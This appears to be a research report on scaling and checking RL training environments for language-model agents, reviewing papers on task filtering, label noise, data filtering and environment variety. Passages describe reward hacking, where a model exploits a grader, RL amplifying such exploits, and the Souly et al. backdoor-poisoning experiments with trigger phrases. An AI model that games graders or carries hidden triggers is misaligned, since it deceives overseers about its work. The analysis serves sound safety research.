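### Cheap tasks with automatic checks

Academic pipelines filter their tasks much as DeepSeek's does. Jiaxin Zhang's survey *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (2026) finds a common sequence across systems for command-line work, programming and tool use. A model writes a task and the code for its environment. Software tries to build the environment and returns any errors to the model for repair. The pipeline discards any environment that still doesn't run, and a strong model then attempts the remaining tasks to show which it can solve.

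Checking that generated environments build and can be solved eliminates many candidates. In AgentWorldModel, a generator of tool-use environments, more than 85% of environments build on the first try. Endless Terminals, a collection of generated command-line tasks, keeps only tasks that a leading model solves at least once in 16 attempts. About half of the tasks that built successfully fail this test. If 85% of a generator's candidates built and half of those passed the second test, about 42% would survive, and each usable task would cost 2.4 times as much to generate as a single candidate.

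The attempts also cost money. At Greenblatt's estimate of 10 cents to $1 per rollout, 16 attempts cost $1.60 to $16 per candidate, or $3.20 to $32 per surviving task if the filter discards half. The 100 attempts in DeepSeek's filter would cost $10 to $100 per candidate. Greenblatt had hard software engineering in mind, so simpler tasks probably cost less, and developers can recover some of the expense by using successful attempts as training data. Even so, checking a task may cost more than writing it, though checking is still much cheaper than the $200 to $2,000 that labs pay vendors.

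Most cheap environments are checked in some way. The usual checks confirm that the software runs, that some attempt can pass, and that the task is neither too easy nor too hard. Very few checks test whether wrong attempts can also pass. This is harder to automate because it requires an attacker who tries to fool the grader, and a way to recognise a false pass without trusting the grader. Jiaxin Zhang reports that the builders of ARE, a platform for simulated environments, had to patch their grader after a model began to exploit it during reinforcement learning.

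Jiaxin Zhang also finds that most systems check only coarsely for overlap with the benchmarks later used to evaluate them. Some exclude a few repositories, while others rely on a benchmark's release date. This matters for claims about scale because a larger collection of generated tasks is more likely to include some that closely resemble benchmark tasks.

### What has happened since September 2025

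Developers have expanded their environments roughly as Greenblatt expected, and both DeepSeek and Qwen credit this with real gains. The published scores don't show either developer jumping ahead of competitors. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3.2 remains below the leading closed models on tool use. Qwen3.5 beat the earlier Qwen3-Max-Thinking by 5 to 20 points on all five benchmarks behind Alibaba Cloud's scaling chart. However, either GPT-5.2 or Claude 4.5 Opus scored higher than Qwen3.5 on each benchmark.

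These results fit Greenblatt's view that better environments help keep progress going, but they are a weak test of it. Alibaba and DeepSeek were catching up, and their strongest competitors may also have been scaling up environments, in a market that Barber and Denain describe as largely closed to outsiders. Showing that environments caused a jump would require evidence that the leading models improved faster than before, and a way to rule out extra compute and better algorithms as the cause.

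Automation has moved faster than Greenblatt guessed in one of his estimates. He thought AI systems would struggle to build high-quality environments mostly on their own. He estimated that human engineers need a few days to build a new class of good environments, and that models might be reliable enough to do such work in perhaps three years. Three months later, DeepSeek described an agent that had built 1,827 environments. But these were small databases with a few functions attached, much simpler than a working copy of an office application, and DeepSeek did not measure how often their graders could be fooled. They may be the kind of mediocre environments that Greenblatt expected models to help build well before they could make good ones.

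Some researchers have meanwhile become less interested in increasing the number of environments. In June 2026, *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* cited two academic projects in which the benefit of adding environments levelled off. Jiaxin Zhang suspected that choosing environments to address a model's weaknesses would help more than generating another large batch. Agent-World, one of the two projects, already works this way. After each round of training, an agent identifies the environments where the model does worst, and the system generates new tasks aimed at those weaknesses.

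## What pretraining and fine-tuning showed about data quality and quantity

The choice between selecting training data carefully and gathering more of it predates the trade in environments. Researchers have studied it repeatedly in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and some results support each side of the present dispute. Later work narrowed the scope of most of those results, and some depend on how models learn by imitation, so they may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

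### Small sets of chosen examples

The best-known result in favour of quality comes from *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter language model on only 1,000 prompts and answers. They selected 750 of these from online forums and how-to guides and wrote 200 of the others themselves. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers tended to prefer the model's answers to those of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, and rated them as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

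Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause by training a smaller model and having ChatGPT score its answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the forum answers used for training by quality and style raised the score by half a point. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples did not raise it. Varied forum questions also worked better than "how to" questions alone, which suggests that variety matters as well as quality.

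They explained the result by arguing that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it a style of answering. If so, the result is little guide to how much data a model needs to learn a new skill. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), a model fine-tuned on the LIMA examples got many mathematics problems wrong, yet it had a higher win rate with a GPT-4o judge than a model fine-tuned on 1,000 mathematics examples. Some of LIMA's success in preference comparisons may therefore have come from style.

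Mathematics benchmarks with known answers avoid that problem, and in 2025 two projects reported similar results on them. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a Google model write out reasoning and an answer for each of 59,029 questions. They dropped badly formatted questions and those that their own base model or a smaller one could already solve. They then drew 1,000 questions from the rest, across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning. Fine-tuning on these raised the base model's score on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition from 26.7% to 50%. Fine-tuning on a random 1,000 gave 36.7%, and fine-tuning on the full collection gave 53.3%. The model trained on the full collection therefore solved one more problem than the model trained on the selected 1,000, a difference well within the margin of error, and its training took 56 times as much computing time.

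*LIMO* (2025) reports 57.1% on AIME after fine-tuning on 817 examples. It limits its "less is more" claim to cases where the base model already knows the subject and the examples demonstrate the reasoning well.

Neither project shows that a small dataset is enough for the best performance. Muennighoff and colleagues list a DeepSeek model that scored 72.6% on AIME after fine-tuning on 800,000 examples, and they call it an open question whether 1,000 could match that. The results aren't directly comparable, because the DeepSeek model was trained to imitate a stronger teacher model.

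*s1* also counted examples with wrong answers as high quality. By the project's own grading, only 53.6% of the answers in the chosen 1,000 were right. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. Their experiment is good evidence for choosing hard, varied tasks, which a program can do cheaply, but much weaker evidence for paying people to check every answer.

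### Learning from mostly wrong labels

The main precedent for tolerating errors comes from image recognition. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled image they added up to 100 images with random labels. A random label is right one time in ten, so at the highest noise level only about 11 labels in 101 were correct. The best network still identified 91% of the digits in a clean test set.

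The paper explains this by the averaging of examples within each training batch. Random labels pull the network toward all ten digits about equally, so their effects roughly cancel, while the small surplus of correct labels consistently pulls it toward the right digit. Larger batches made training more robust, as this explanation predicts. Accuracy also stayed high when the wrong labels were concentrated on particular digits, until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one.

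Rolnick and colleagues kept the number of correct labels fixed while adding wrong ones. The number of correct labels needed grew with the noise. To reach 90% accuracy, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Including the random labels, the total rose from about 22,000 examples to 510,000, or 23 times as many. Training on that many examples is practical when each is a small image. In reinforcement learning, each extra task may require hundreds of rollouts, so relying on volume to outweigh errors takes far more compute.

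The experiment also covered only some kinds of error. A wrong label could depend on which digit the image showed, but not on anything else about the image. These errors resemble random grading errors rather than systematic ones. Rolnick and colleagues say they did not study errors chosen by an adversary.

### Why the best filter depends on the compute budget

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that the choice between quality and quantity can depend on how long the model trains. They trained models to match images with captions, using 128 million pairs from the web. A common filter keeps the 10% of pairs whose image and caption match best. When models trained on 128 million samples, counting repeats, they saw each kept pair about ten times, and filtering beat not filtering by an average of 7.5 percentage points across 18 tests. Beyond about 450 million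 samples, or 35 passes over the filtered data, training without the filter did better.

The filtered pairs lost value because the model kept seeing them again. To predict when this matters, Goyal and colleagues began with a standard formula for how a model's error falls with training:

y = a × n^b + d

Here y is the error, n the number of samples seen, a a constant that sets the scale, and d the error that no amount of training removes. The exponent b is negative and measures how useful the data is. When they ranked the pairs by quality and divided them into tenths, b was −0.18 for the best tenth and −0.10 for the fourth-best. They then assumed that b shrinks toward zero with repetition. On the k-th pass over the same data it becomes

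b_k = b × (1/2)^((k − 1)/τ)

where τ is the number of further passes after which the data is half as useful. If n_j is the number of samples seen by the end of pass j, the removable part of the error after k passes is

a × n₁^b₁ × (n₂/n₁)^b₂ × … × (n_k/n_(k−1))^b_k

Goyal and colleagues found that after four passes over the best tenth of the data, another pass was less useful than unseen data from the fourth-best tenth. Setting τ = 4 is consistent with this and makes the arithmetic easy. The table compares one more pass over the best tenth with as many new samples from the fourth-best tenth.

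| Pass | b for the repeated best tenth | Removable error cut by repeating | Removable error cut by new, worse data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.151 | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| 3 | −0.127 | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| 4 | −0.107 | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| 5 | −0.090 | 2.0% | 2.2% |

The law can also predict results for data mixtures that nobody has trained on. For recognising objects in photographs, it predicted that the top 10% of the data would work best up to about 100 million samples seen, the top 20% from there to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. The switch to the top 20% comes only after about eight passes over the top 10%, probably because a looser filter mixes in weaker data from the start and loses some of the early gains.

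Goyal and colleagues tested only image-caption models, and they don't know whether the fitted numbers hold for a collection 100 times larger. They also searched only negative values of b, which assumes that all data helps at least a little, so the law can't describe data that makes a model worse.

Later experiments showed a similar pattern in text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimates that the best share of documents to keep grows as compute to the power of 0.25 in one web collection and 0.14 in another. With ten times the compute, the best share would be about 1.8 times as large for the first collection and 1.4 times as large for the second.

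Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether a developer with enough compute should filter at all. They took about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and compared training on all of it with training on the 2% to 50% that each of five common filters kept. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do better on the unfiltered text than on the output of four of the filters. But models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on the output of any filter. Even documents with their words shuffled into random order eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

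Developers still have reason to filter for now. Mohri and colleagues project that a developer training on a full archive of 240 trillion tokens would need about 10^30 arithmetic operations before unfiltered text gave better results than text passed through a standard filter. That is roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs so far.

The paper also distinguishes useless text from false text. It predicts that a model will learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if it reads this often enough. Common Crawl seems to contain relatively little false text of this kind. For four exam subjects, a language model classified web documents that mentioned the right keywords, and documents supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by at least ten to one.

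Environments can be bad in both ways. An impossible task is like shuffled text because it mostly wastes compute, while a gameable task is more like the sentence about Copenhagen. The finding about repetition probably applies too, since a model stops learning from a task once every rollout passes. A lab with a lot of compute and few audited tasks will use them up and may then gain from adding less carefully chosen ones, as long as those are less useful but not gameable.

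Filtering text also takes much less compute than checking tasks. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), even the most thorough filtering of pretraining text added less than 1% to training compute. DeepSeek's filter for generated tasks took up to 100 attempts per task, which would add as much as 31% to the 320 lifetime rollouts in Mechanize's estimate.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a few malicious examples can do as much harm in a large dataset as in a small one. People usually describe data quality as a percentage, such as the share of tasks with a broken grader. A percentage can hide this kind of harm, because the same number of bad examples is a smaller share of a larger dataset.

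"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes an experiment in which researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text, as developers normally do. To create a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger, they added documents that began normally, then contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and otherwise wrote normally. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

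Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

If one task in 1,000 has the same exploitable flaw, growing a collection from 10,000 tasks to a million raises the number of tasks with that flaw from 10 to 1,000. If the number of flawed tasks matters more than their share, the larger collection is more dangerous even though its measured quality is unchanged.

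Accidental flaws may be less potent than deliberate poison, however. The poisoned documents all paired the same phrase with the same response, and nothing in the clean data trained the model to respond to it differently. Flaws in environments are more varied, and a trick that works on a flawed task will often fail on a sound one. Souly and colleagues also tested only simple backdoors. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of them, and the researchers did not test whether any would survive the later training that developers use to make models safe. Their result is a good reason to report the number of flawed tasks as well as the percentage, but a lab can't use it to work out how many flawed tasks are tolerable.

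### Where the analogy with reinforcement learning fails

A model trained by imitation learns to match its data, including the errors, because its loss is lowest when the probability it gives each answer equals how often that answer appears in similar cases. In the digit experiment with 100 random labels per correct one, a perfectly fitted network would give the right digit a probability of 10.9% and each wrong digit 9.9%. It would still classify nearly every image correctly if it output the most probable digit. If it instead picked a digit at random according to those probabilities, it would be right 11% of the time.

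Language models usually choose their words partly at random. If 1% of the example solutions for some kind of task cheat, a model that imitates them well will cheat about 1% of the time on similar tasks. Imitation alone doesn't train the model to cheat more often than its examples do.

Reinforcement learning does. Suppose that an exploit always passes a flawed grader, while an honest attempt passes 40% of the time. If the model uses the exploit with probability p, its average reward on that task is

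p + 0.4 × (1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.6p

This is highest when p is 1, so training pushes the model toward using the exploit every time. If each update multiplied the odds of the exploit by 1.5, its frequency would rise from 1% to more than 50% in 12 updates. A few cheating examples in the fine-tuning data could produce that initial 1%, which reinforcement learning would then amplify. The cancellation that protected Rolnick and colleagues' networks doesn't occur here, because every reward for the exploit pushes the model toward using it more.

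An incorrect verdict also does more damage than an incorrect example. In *s1*, a wrong final answer was a few tokens at the end of long reasoning, and the model could still learn from the rest. In GRPO, the verdict on the final answer sets the advantage of every token in the rollout. Even if a model can learn to reason well from examples that are nearly half wrong, it may not do so with a grader that is wrong nearly half the time.

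Reinforcement learning has one corrective that imitation lacks. If the model tries a trick it learned on a flawed task on a sound one, and other rollouts in the group pass honestly, the trick gets a negative advantage. How much this helps depends on whether the model can tell flawed tasks from sound ones. If flawed tasks have a visible sign, such as a repository history that contains the later fix, the model could learn to cheat only when it sees that sign, much as Souly and colleagues' models produced gibberish only after the trigger.

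The harm from a flaw also depends on which model trains on the task. A model trains on any false sentence in its training text, even one it would never have written, but a flaw in a grader has no effect until a rollout exploits it. If a model finds an exploit once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 64 rollouts has a 6% chance of containing it, and 320 rollouts over five runs have a 27% chance. A stronger model might find it in the first group. A lab therefore can't assume that a task is safe for a new model because it caused no trouble with earlier ones.

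## Experiments that vary the number of environments

Research on how much variety a learner needs predates language model agents. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates the levels. The layout and artwork change from level to level, but the rules stay the same. For each game, the researchers trained agents on fixed collections of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on levels outside the collection.

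Agents trained on small collections of levels scored much higher on those levels than on new ones, and in some games it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. Every agent trained for 200 million steps, so those with more levels had no more practice overall. An agent with 100 levels averaged two million steps on each, compared with 2,000 for an agent with 100,000 levels. In many games, adding levels to an already large collection even raised scores on the training levels.

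Under Zhang and colleagues' proposed definition, Procgen's levels are tasks, because the rules don't change between them. The experiment shows that an agent may need thousands of tasks to learn one game properly, but not that practising more games helps with a new one. Procgen's agents also started with no knowledge of the world, whereas a language model has already learned a lot in pretraining.

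### Training in one environment and testing in four others

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested language models on new rules as well as new tasks. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time, then tested each model in all five: an online shop (WebShop), question answering with search results (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), household chores described in text (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). The table gives the change in score in percentage points.

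| Trained in | 3B, same environment | 3B, other four | 7B, same environment | 7B, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the 3B model gained 51 points in the environment it trained in and 3.3 points in the others. The 7B model gained 41 and 3.4. The results differed greatly between pairs of environments. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, while training on BabyAI lowered it to 10.3.

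The models generalized much better to new tasks within the same environment. When the 7B model trained only on WebShop's easier tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5, compared with 81.4 when it trained on the harder tasks themselves. Much of what the models learned was therefore probably specific to one environment, such as which commands it accepts and how to read its responses. Xi and colleagues likewise link the weak transfer between environments to differences in background knowledge and in the form of observations and actions.

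The researchers averaged eight attempts per test task, which reduces noise from testing but not variation between training runs. The gains within an environment are far too large to be explained by that variation. A three-point change in other environments could be partly chance, although eight of the ten averages are positive.

Xi and colleagues also trained models in several environments. Training in one environment after another added new skills with little loss of old ones, and mixing the environments gave a better overall balance. But when a model has trained in all five environments, its scores in them don't measure how well it would do in a new one.

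### One programming environment or four

To isolate the effect of variety, an experiment can keep the number of tasks fixed and spread them over more environments. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, did this with 20,000 problems that a language model had generated. One Qwen3-8B model trained on 20,000 problems from a single environment, called induction, in which it writes a function that reproduces given examples. Another trained on 5,000 problems from each of four environments:

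- induction, as above
- deduction, in which the model predicts a function's output
- abduction, in which it finds an input that produces a given output
- fuzzing, in which it finds an input that makes a test fail

The model trained in four environments did better on two benchmarks in mathematics, which was outside the training domain. On new programming problems, its first attempts succeeded slightly less often, but it solved more problems when allowed ten attempts. Unlike the induction-only training, its training didn't favour easy problems at the expense of medium ones.

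Both models had the same number of problems and eight rollouts per problem, so this is one of the better-controlled comparisons. It still can't separate the effect of the number of environments from the effect of their content. Predicting a program's output requires step-by-step calculation, which may be closer to mathematics than writing a program is. If a model trained on 20,000 deduction problems did equally well, the gain would be due to deduction rather than variety. Sancaktar and colleagues repeated many of their other experiments with three random seeds, but they don't say how many they used for this one, and they show its results only as curves.

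They also compared the four-environment collection with 25,000 real problems from programming contests. The smaller but more varied collection again led to better mathematics scores, for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. This comparison is less informative about variety because the source of the problems also differs.

Training on 81,000 contest problems levelled off early over three seeds, much as training on 25,000 did, so the extra problems helped little. Sancaktar and colleagues suspect that a lack of diversity or structure limited the gains. But they also saw the model's answers become less random during training, which leaves fewer new approaches for it to learn from. If that caused the plateau, adding environments would help only if they kept the model exploring.

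### From 10 to 80 applications

In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested larger numbers of environments with agents that operate software by looking at the screen. Their collection has 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, of which 16 are desktop applications and 94 are imitation web applications that coding agents built. They judged reinforcement learning too expensive for this experiment, so they used distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on Claude Sonnet 4.6's successful attempts at the tasks.

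| Setting | Environments | Successful rollouts | Rollouts per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Middle | 80 | 3,000 | 38 |
| Broad | 80 | 6,000 | 75 |

Wang and colleagues report that moving from the narrow to the middle setting modestly improved performance on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of computer tasks, and that moving from the middle to the broad setting improved it substantially more. Doubling the rollouts therefore helped more than using eight times as many environments.

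They nevertheless conclude that more environments bring gains that "trajectory volume alone cannot recover". The broad model did beat the narrow one with a quarter as many rollouts per environment, but it had twice as many in total. To support their conclusion, they would have needed a fourth model, trained on 6,000 rollouts from the original 10 environments. If it had matched the broad model, the extra 70 environments would have been unnecessary.

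The environments for this experiment were all web applications, while the benchmark includes desktop programs such as spreadsheets and code editors. The test therefore involved unfamiliar software, though the model still worked from screenshots. The bigger limitation is that the student was trained by distillation, only on a stronger model's successes, so the experiment can't show how variety affects a model that has to find its own solutions. It also can't show whether variety makes grader errors more or less harmful, because imitation doesn't amplify an exploit as reinforcement learning does.

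Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the same starting model in separate runs on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks. The largest set gave the highest score, which showed no sign of levelling off, while scores from the other two sets stayed closer to the starting score. This differs from the plateau in contest programming, perhaps because 12,000 tasks is still few for a collection that covers so many applications.

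Wang and colleagues trained their finished models with reinforcement learning on 10,858 tasks in more than 80 environments. The models improved less on WebArena, a benchmark whose sites were not in the training set, than on OSWorld-Verified. The smaller model gained 3.7 points on WebArena and 7.6 on OSWorld-Verified, while the larger model gained 2.0 and 10.4. The largest reinforcement learning experiments used only one seed each, so a gain of 2.0 is weak evidence of transfer.

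### From 50 to 85 tool-use environments

*ENVFACTORY* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest claim of diminishing returns. Its agents study real online services and build small working versions, each with a database and tools. The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 on random subsets of 50 and 75 environments and on the full set of 85, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. For every model size, the average score on multi-turn conversations in BFCL, a tool-use benchmark, rose with each increase in environments. The gain from 50 to 75 was larger than the gain from 75 to 85.

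However, the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10. If every environment raised the score by the same amount, the second gain would be 40% of the first. If the score grew with the logarithm of the number of environments, a common form of diminishing returns, the second gain would be ln(85/75) / ln(75/50), or 31% of the first. Distinguishing 31% from 40% would take much more precise measurements than a comparison of three training sets is likely to provide.

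Xu and colleagues also don't say whether they kept the number of tasks fixed. The full collection has 2,575 training conversations, about 30 per environment. If the model trained on 50 environments used only the conversations from those environments, it trained on about 1,500, and some of the later gain came from having more tasks.

They also compare their models with published ones trained on larger collections from AgentWorldModel and EnvScaler, a similar generator. The scores below are for multi-turn BFCL tasks.

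| Collection | Environments | Tasks | Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 33.5 | 41.3 |
| AgentWorldModel | 526 | 3,315 | Reinforcement learning | 40.8 | 42.3 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 953 | Reinforcement learning | 41.4 | 44.4 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 45.0 | 51.9 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 48.5 | 49.0 |

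Among models trained only with reinforcement learning, those trained on 85 environments did at least as well as those trained on 526. Among models that began with imitation, EnvFactory led at one model size and EnvScaler at the other. The collections also differ in task design, rewards and training procedure, so we can't isolate the effect of the number of environments from the table, but the results show that those other differences can outweigh a sixfold difference in number.

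Even a small benefit from variety may justify building more environments, because building them takes a small share of the tokens. Xu and colleagues used about 223,000 tokens to build an environment and 214,000 to generate one conversation for reinforcement learning. Their 85 environments took less than 3% of all the tokens used for generation, so spreading the same number of conversations over twice as many environments would add less than 3% to the total. Auditing work would grow faster than token use, because each new environment has its own code and rules to check.

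### Combining 50 environments or using 300 singly

*Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses much simpler environments. Each consists of a function, an input generator, a written description and a grader that compares the model's answer with the function's output. The model works everything out in text, without tools. Most of these environments would probably count as families of tasks under Zhang and colleagues' definition.

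The RACES method joins functions when the output of one has the right type to be the input of another. For example, one function might sort a list and the next might add up every other number in it. In one kind of combined problem, the model has to give the result of each step. In another, the order of the functions is hidden, and the model has to find an order that produces a given final result. A third kind puts several unrelated problems in the same prompt. A program can grade all of these exactly by running the functions.

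The table shows the average scores of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on benchmarks of programming, mathematics, puzzles, instruction following and long documents. The model scored 49.2 before this training.

| Original environments | Used singly | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.2 | 50.8 |
| 300 | 50.4 | 51.9 |

Used singly, the first 50 environments raised the score by 1.0 point and the next 250 raised it by only 0.2. Combining 50 environments gave a slightly higher score than using all 300 singly. Xiang and colleagues present combining environments as more efficient, since it needed only a sixth as many.

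The difference of 0.4 points is small. In another experiment, Xiang and colleagues trained the same model on combinations of two, three, four, five and six functions, and it scored 50.8, 50.7, 51.0, 51.2 and 50.7. They see a steady improvement up to five followed by a decline, but the second score is lower than the first, and the whole range is half a point. If chance can move a score by that much, the differences of 0.4 and 0.2 points are not evidence of an effect. The 1.5-point difference between the two ways of using 300 environments is more convincing, as is the result for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which scored 50.2 with 50 combined environments and 48.8 with 300 used singly.

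Xiang and colleagues trained each 4-billion-parameter model on 6,400 problems for 200 updates, with eight rollouts per problem. But a combined problem contains at least two smaller ones and requires a longer answer, so the models trained on combinations got more practice and used more compute. Their problems were also harder. The models trained on uncombined environments earned higher rewards in training, yet their benchmark scores soon stopped improving, which suggests that their problems had become too easy. Training on 300 harder uncombined environments would show whether combining has any benefit beyond making problems harder.

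Composition could still strengthen the case for auditing. Checking 50 functions also checks the main components of every problem built from them, and Xiang and colleagues generated tens of thousands of such combinations. Any error left in a function carries over into the problems that use it. If each function has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a chain of five has about a 10% chance of containing at least one error.

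### Why more environments help less and less

Some diminishing returns are to be expected if each environment gives practice in only a few of the skills that a model needs. Suppose that 2% of a generator's environments require a particular skill. The chance that at least one of n randomly chosen environments requires it is

1 − 0.98^n

This is 18% for 10 environments, 64% for 50, 80% for 80 and more than 99% for 300. Common skills appear almost immediately, and later environments mostly repeat them. A skill that the generator never includes stays at 0% no matter how many environments it produces.

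The result from RACES fits this explanation, as does the levelling off reported in Jiaxin Zhang's survey. But a fixed number of tasks can produce a similar pattern. Spreading 6,400 problems over 300 environments instead of 50 cuts the number per environment from 128 to about 21, and Procgen showed that a learner with too few tasks may not learn even one set of rules well. The best number of environments therefore depends on how many tasks a lab can train on, and a lab that trains on millions may benefit more from variety than experiments with a few thousand tasks suggest.

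These experiments also say little about unchecked environments, since the generated collections passed through automatic checks of some kind before training.

### Choosing the mix instead of adding to it

Choosing environments to address a model's weaknesses, as Jiaxin Zhang suggests, could avoid much of this repetition. If only 2% of randomly generated environments require the missing skill, as in the example above, it takes 50 on average to get one that does. Wang and colleagues apply a mild version of this idea. They used a government list of occupations and data on how people use software to choose which web applications to imitate, and they limited each category to at most 21% of the tasks.

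The mix of difficulties also matters. Sancaktar and colleagues sorted programming problems by how often a much larger model than Qwen3-8B solved them, then trained Qwen3-8B on 3,036 easy, medium or hard ones. The medium problems, with pass rates of 41% to 59%, gave comparable or better results overall than the easy ones, and better results on harder test problems. Qwen3-8B learned much more slowly from the hard ones, with pass rates of 5% to 16%, because it rarely earned a reward.

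Changing the order of the tasks can also help, but the best order seems to vary. Xi and colleagues usually got the best results by training on easier tasks first. In TextCraft, the 7B model scored 83.8% this way and 80.9% with mixed difficulties. In SearchQA, however, mixing was better for both models. Sancaktar and colleagues found that moving from medium problems to easier ones was more balanced than going from easy to hard. Starting with the hardest problems made results vary much more between seeds, so a single training run can be misleading.

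Both groups achieved these gains without new environments. Sancaktar and colleagues also showed the generating model how often a solver had succeeded on a problem and asked it to revise the problem accordingly. After filtering, this left about four times as many usable problems as generating the same number independently.

### Varying the harness

A harness also affects what a model learns, because it determines how the model writes its actions, how much of the history it sees and how many steps it may take. During reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues' model went from issuing about one action per turn to between 1.4 and 1.9, which shortened rollouts by 33% to 45% without lowering performance. They attribute the increase in actions per turn to the step limit, since a model that combined actions was more likely to finish in time and earn the reward.

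The habit of combining actions therefore came from a rule that all the applications shared, and adding more applications under the same rule would only reinforce the habit. It would be useless in a harness that accepts one action at a time. The model had also learned some caution, since Wang and colleagues found that it did not combine actions when it needed to see an uncertain result first.

Most of the experiments on the number of environments kept the interface the same. EnvFactory presents all its tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to software, and every RACES problem is a single text prompt. Xi and colleagues' environments did differ in their commands and observations, and skills transferred poorly between them. But the environments also differed in subject matter, so the results can't show how much of the poor transfer was due to the interface.

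A direct test would keep the tasks and graders fixed and train one model with a single harness and another with several, using the same number of rollouts. Both models would then be tested in a harness that neither had used in training. None of these five projects ran that test. If varying the harness helped, developers could add variety without building more environments, since 10 harnesses and 80 compatible environments give 800 combinations. Most of the graders could stay the same, but developers would have to check each harness carefully, because a bug in one would affect every task that runs on it.

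## Experiments that compare checked with unchecked environments

A direct test of the tradeoff between checking and quantity would compare training on checked and unchecked environments at more than one scale. Researchers have done this for simulated robots. The closest experiments with language models vary the quality of the tasks or graders, but not their number.

### Validated and raw scenes at two scales

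*EnvDreamer* (Swain, Han and Torralba, 2026) used language models to generate furnished indoor scenes in a video game engine. A simulated robot learns to find a named kind of object in each scene using only camera images. Validation programs reject scenes with clipped furniture, disconnected rooms or targets that the robot can't reach. The researchers trained policies (the networks that choose the robot's actions) on 10,000 or 20,000 scenes. Half of the policies trained on validated scenes and half on raw scenes that had skipped the physics and reachability checks. All had the same training budget. The table gives success rates in percent on four navigation benchmarks.

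| Training scenes | ArchitecTHOR | RoboTHOR | HM3D | AI2-iTHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 raw | 23.1 | 40.5 | 7.3 | 68.9 |
| 10,000 validated | 27.3 | 47.2 | 8.4 | 72.6 |
| 20,000 raw | 28.7 | 49.8 | 8.8 | 73.4 |
| 20,000 validated | 32.9 | 56.8 | 9.7 | 76.9 |

In Swain and colleagues' comparison, 20,000 raw scenes gave higher success than 10,000 validated ones on all four benchmarks, by 0.4 to 2.6 points. These results don't support their conclusion that the validated scenes "match or exceed" the raw ones and that improving quality is therefore more efficient than increasing scale. On HM3D and AI2-iTHOR, the gap is smaller than the reported margin of error on each score. It is larger than the margins on ArchitecTHOR (1.4 points against about 1.0) and RoboTHOR (2.6 points against about 1.5). The validated set therefore came close to the raw one with half as many scenes, but probably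 didn't match it on every benchmark.

Validating 10,000 scenes raised success by 1.1 to 6.7 points, while doubling the number of raw scenes raised it by 1.5 to 9.3. The gain from validation was about three quarters of the gain from doubling, so 10,000 validated scenes were about as useful as 17,000 raw ones. Validation helped about as much at 20,000 scenes as at 10,000, so there is no sign that using more scenes made up for their defects.

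The results need some caution. The researchers describe the raw sets as subsets of a dataset in which every scene passed validation, which can't be right, and their supplement still has placeholders for results.

### Repairing generated websites

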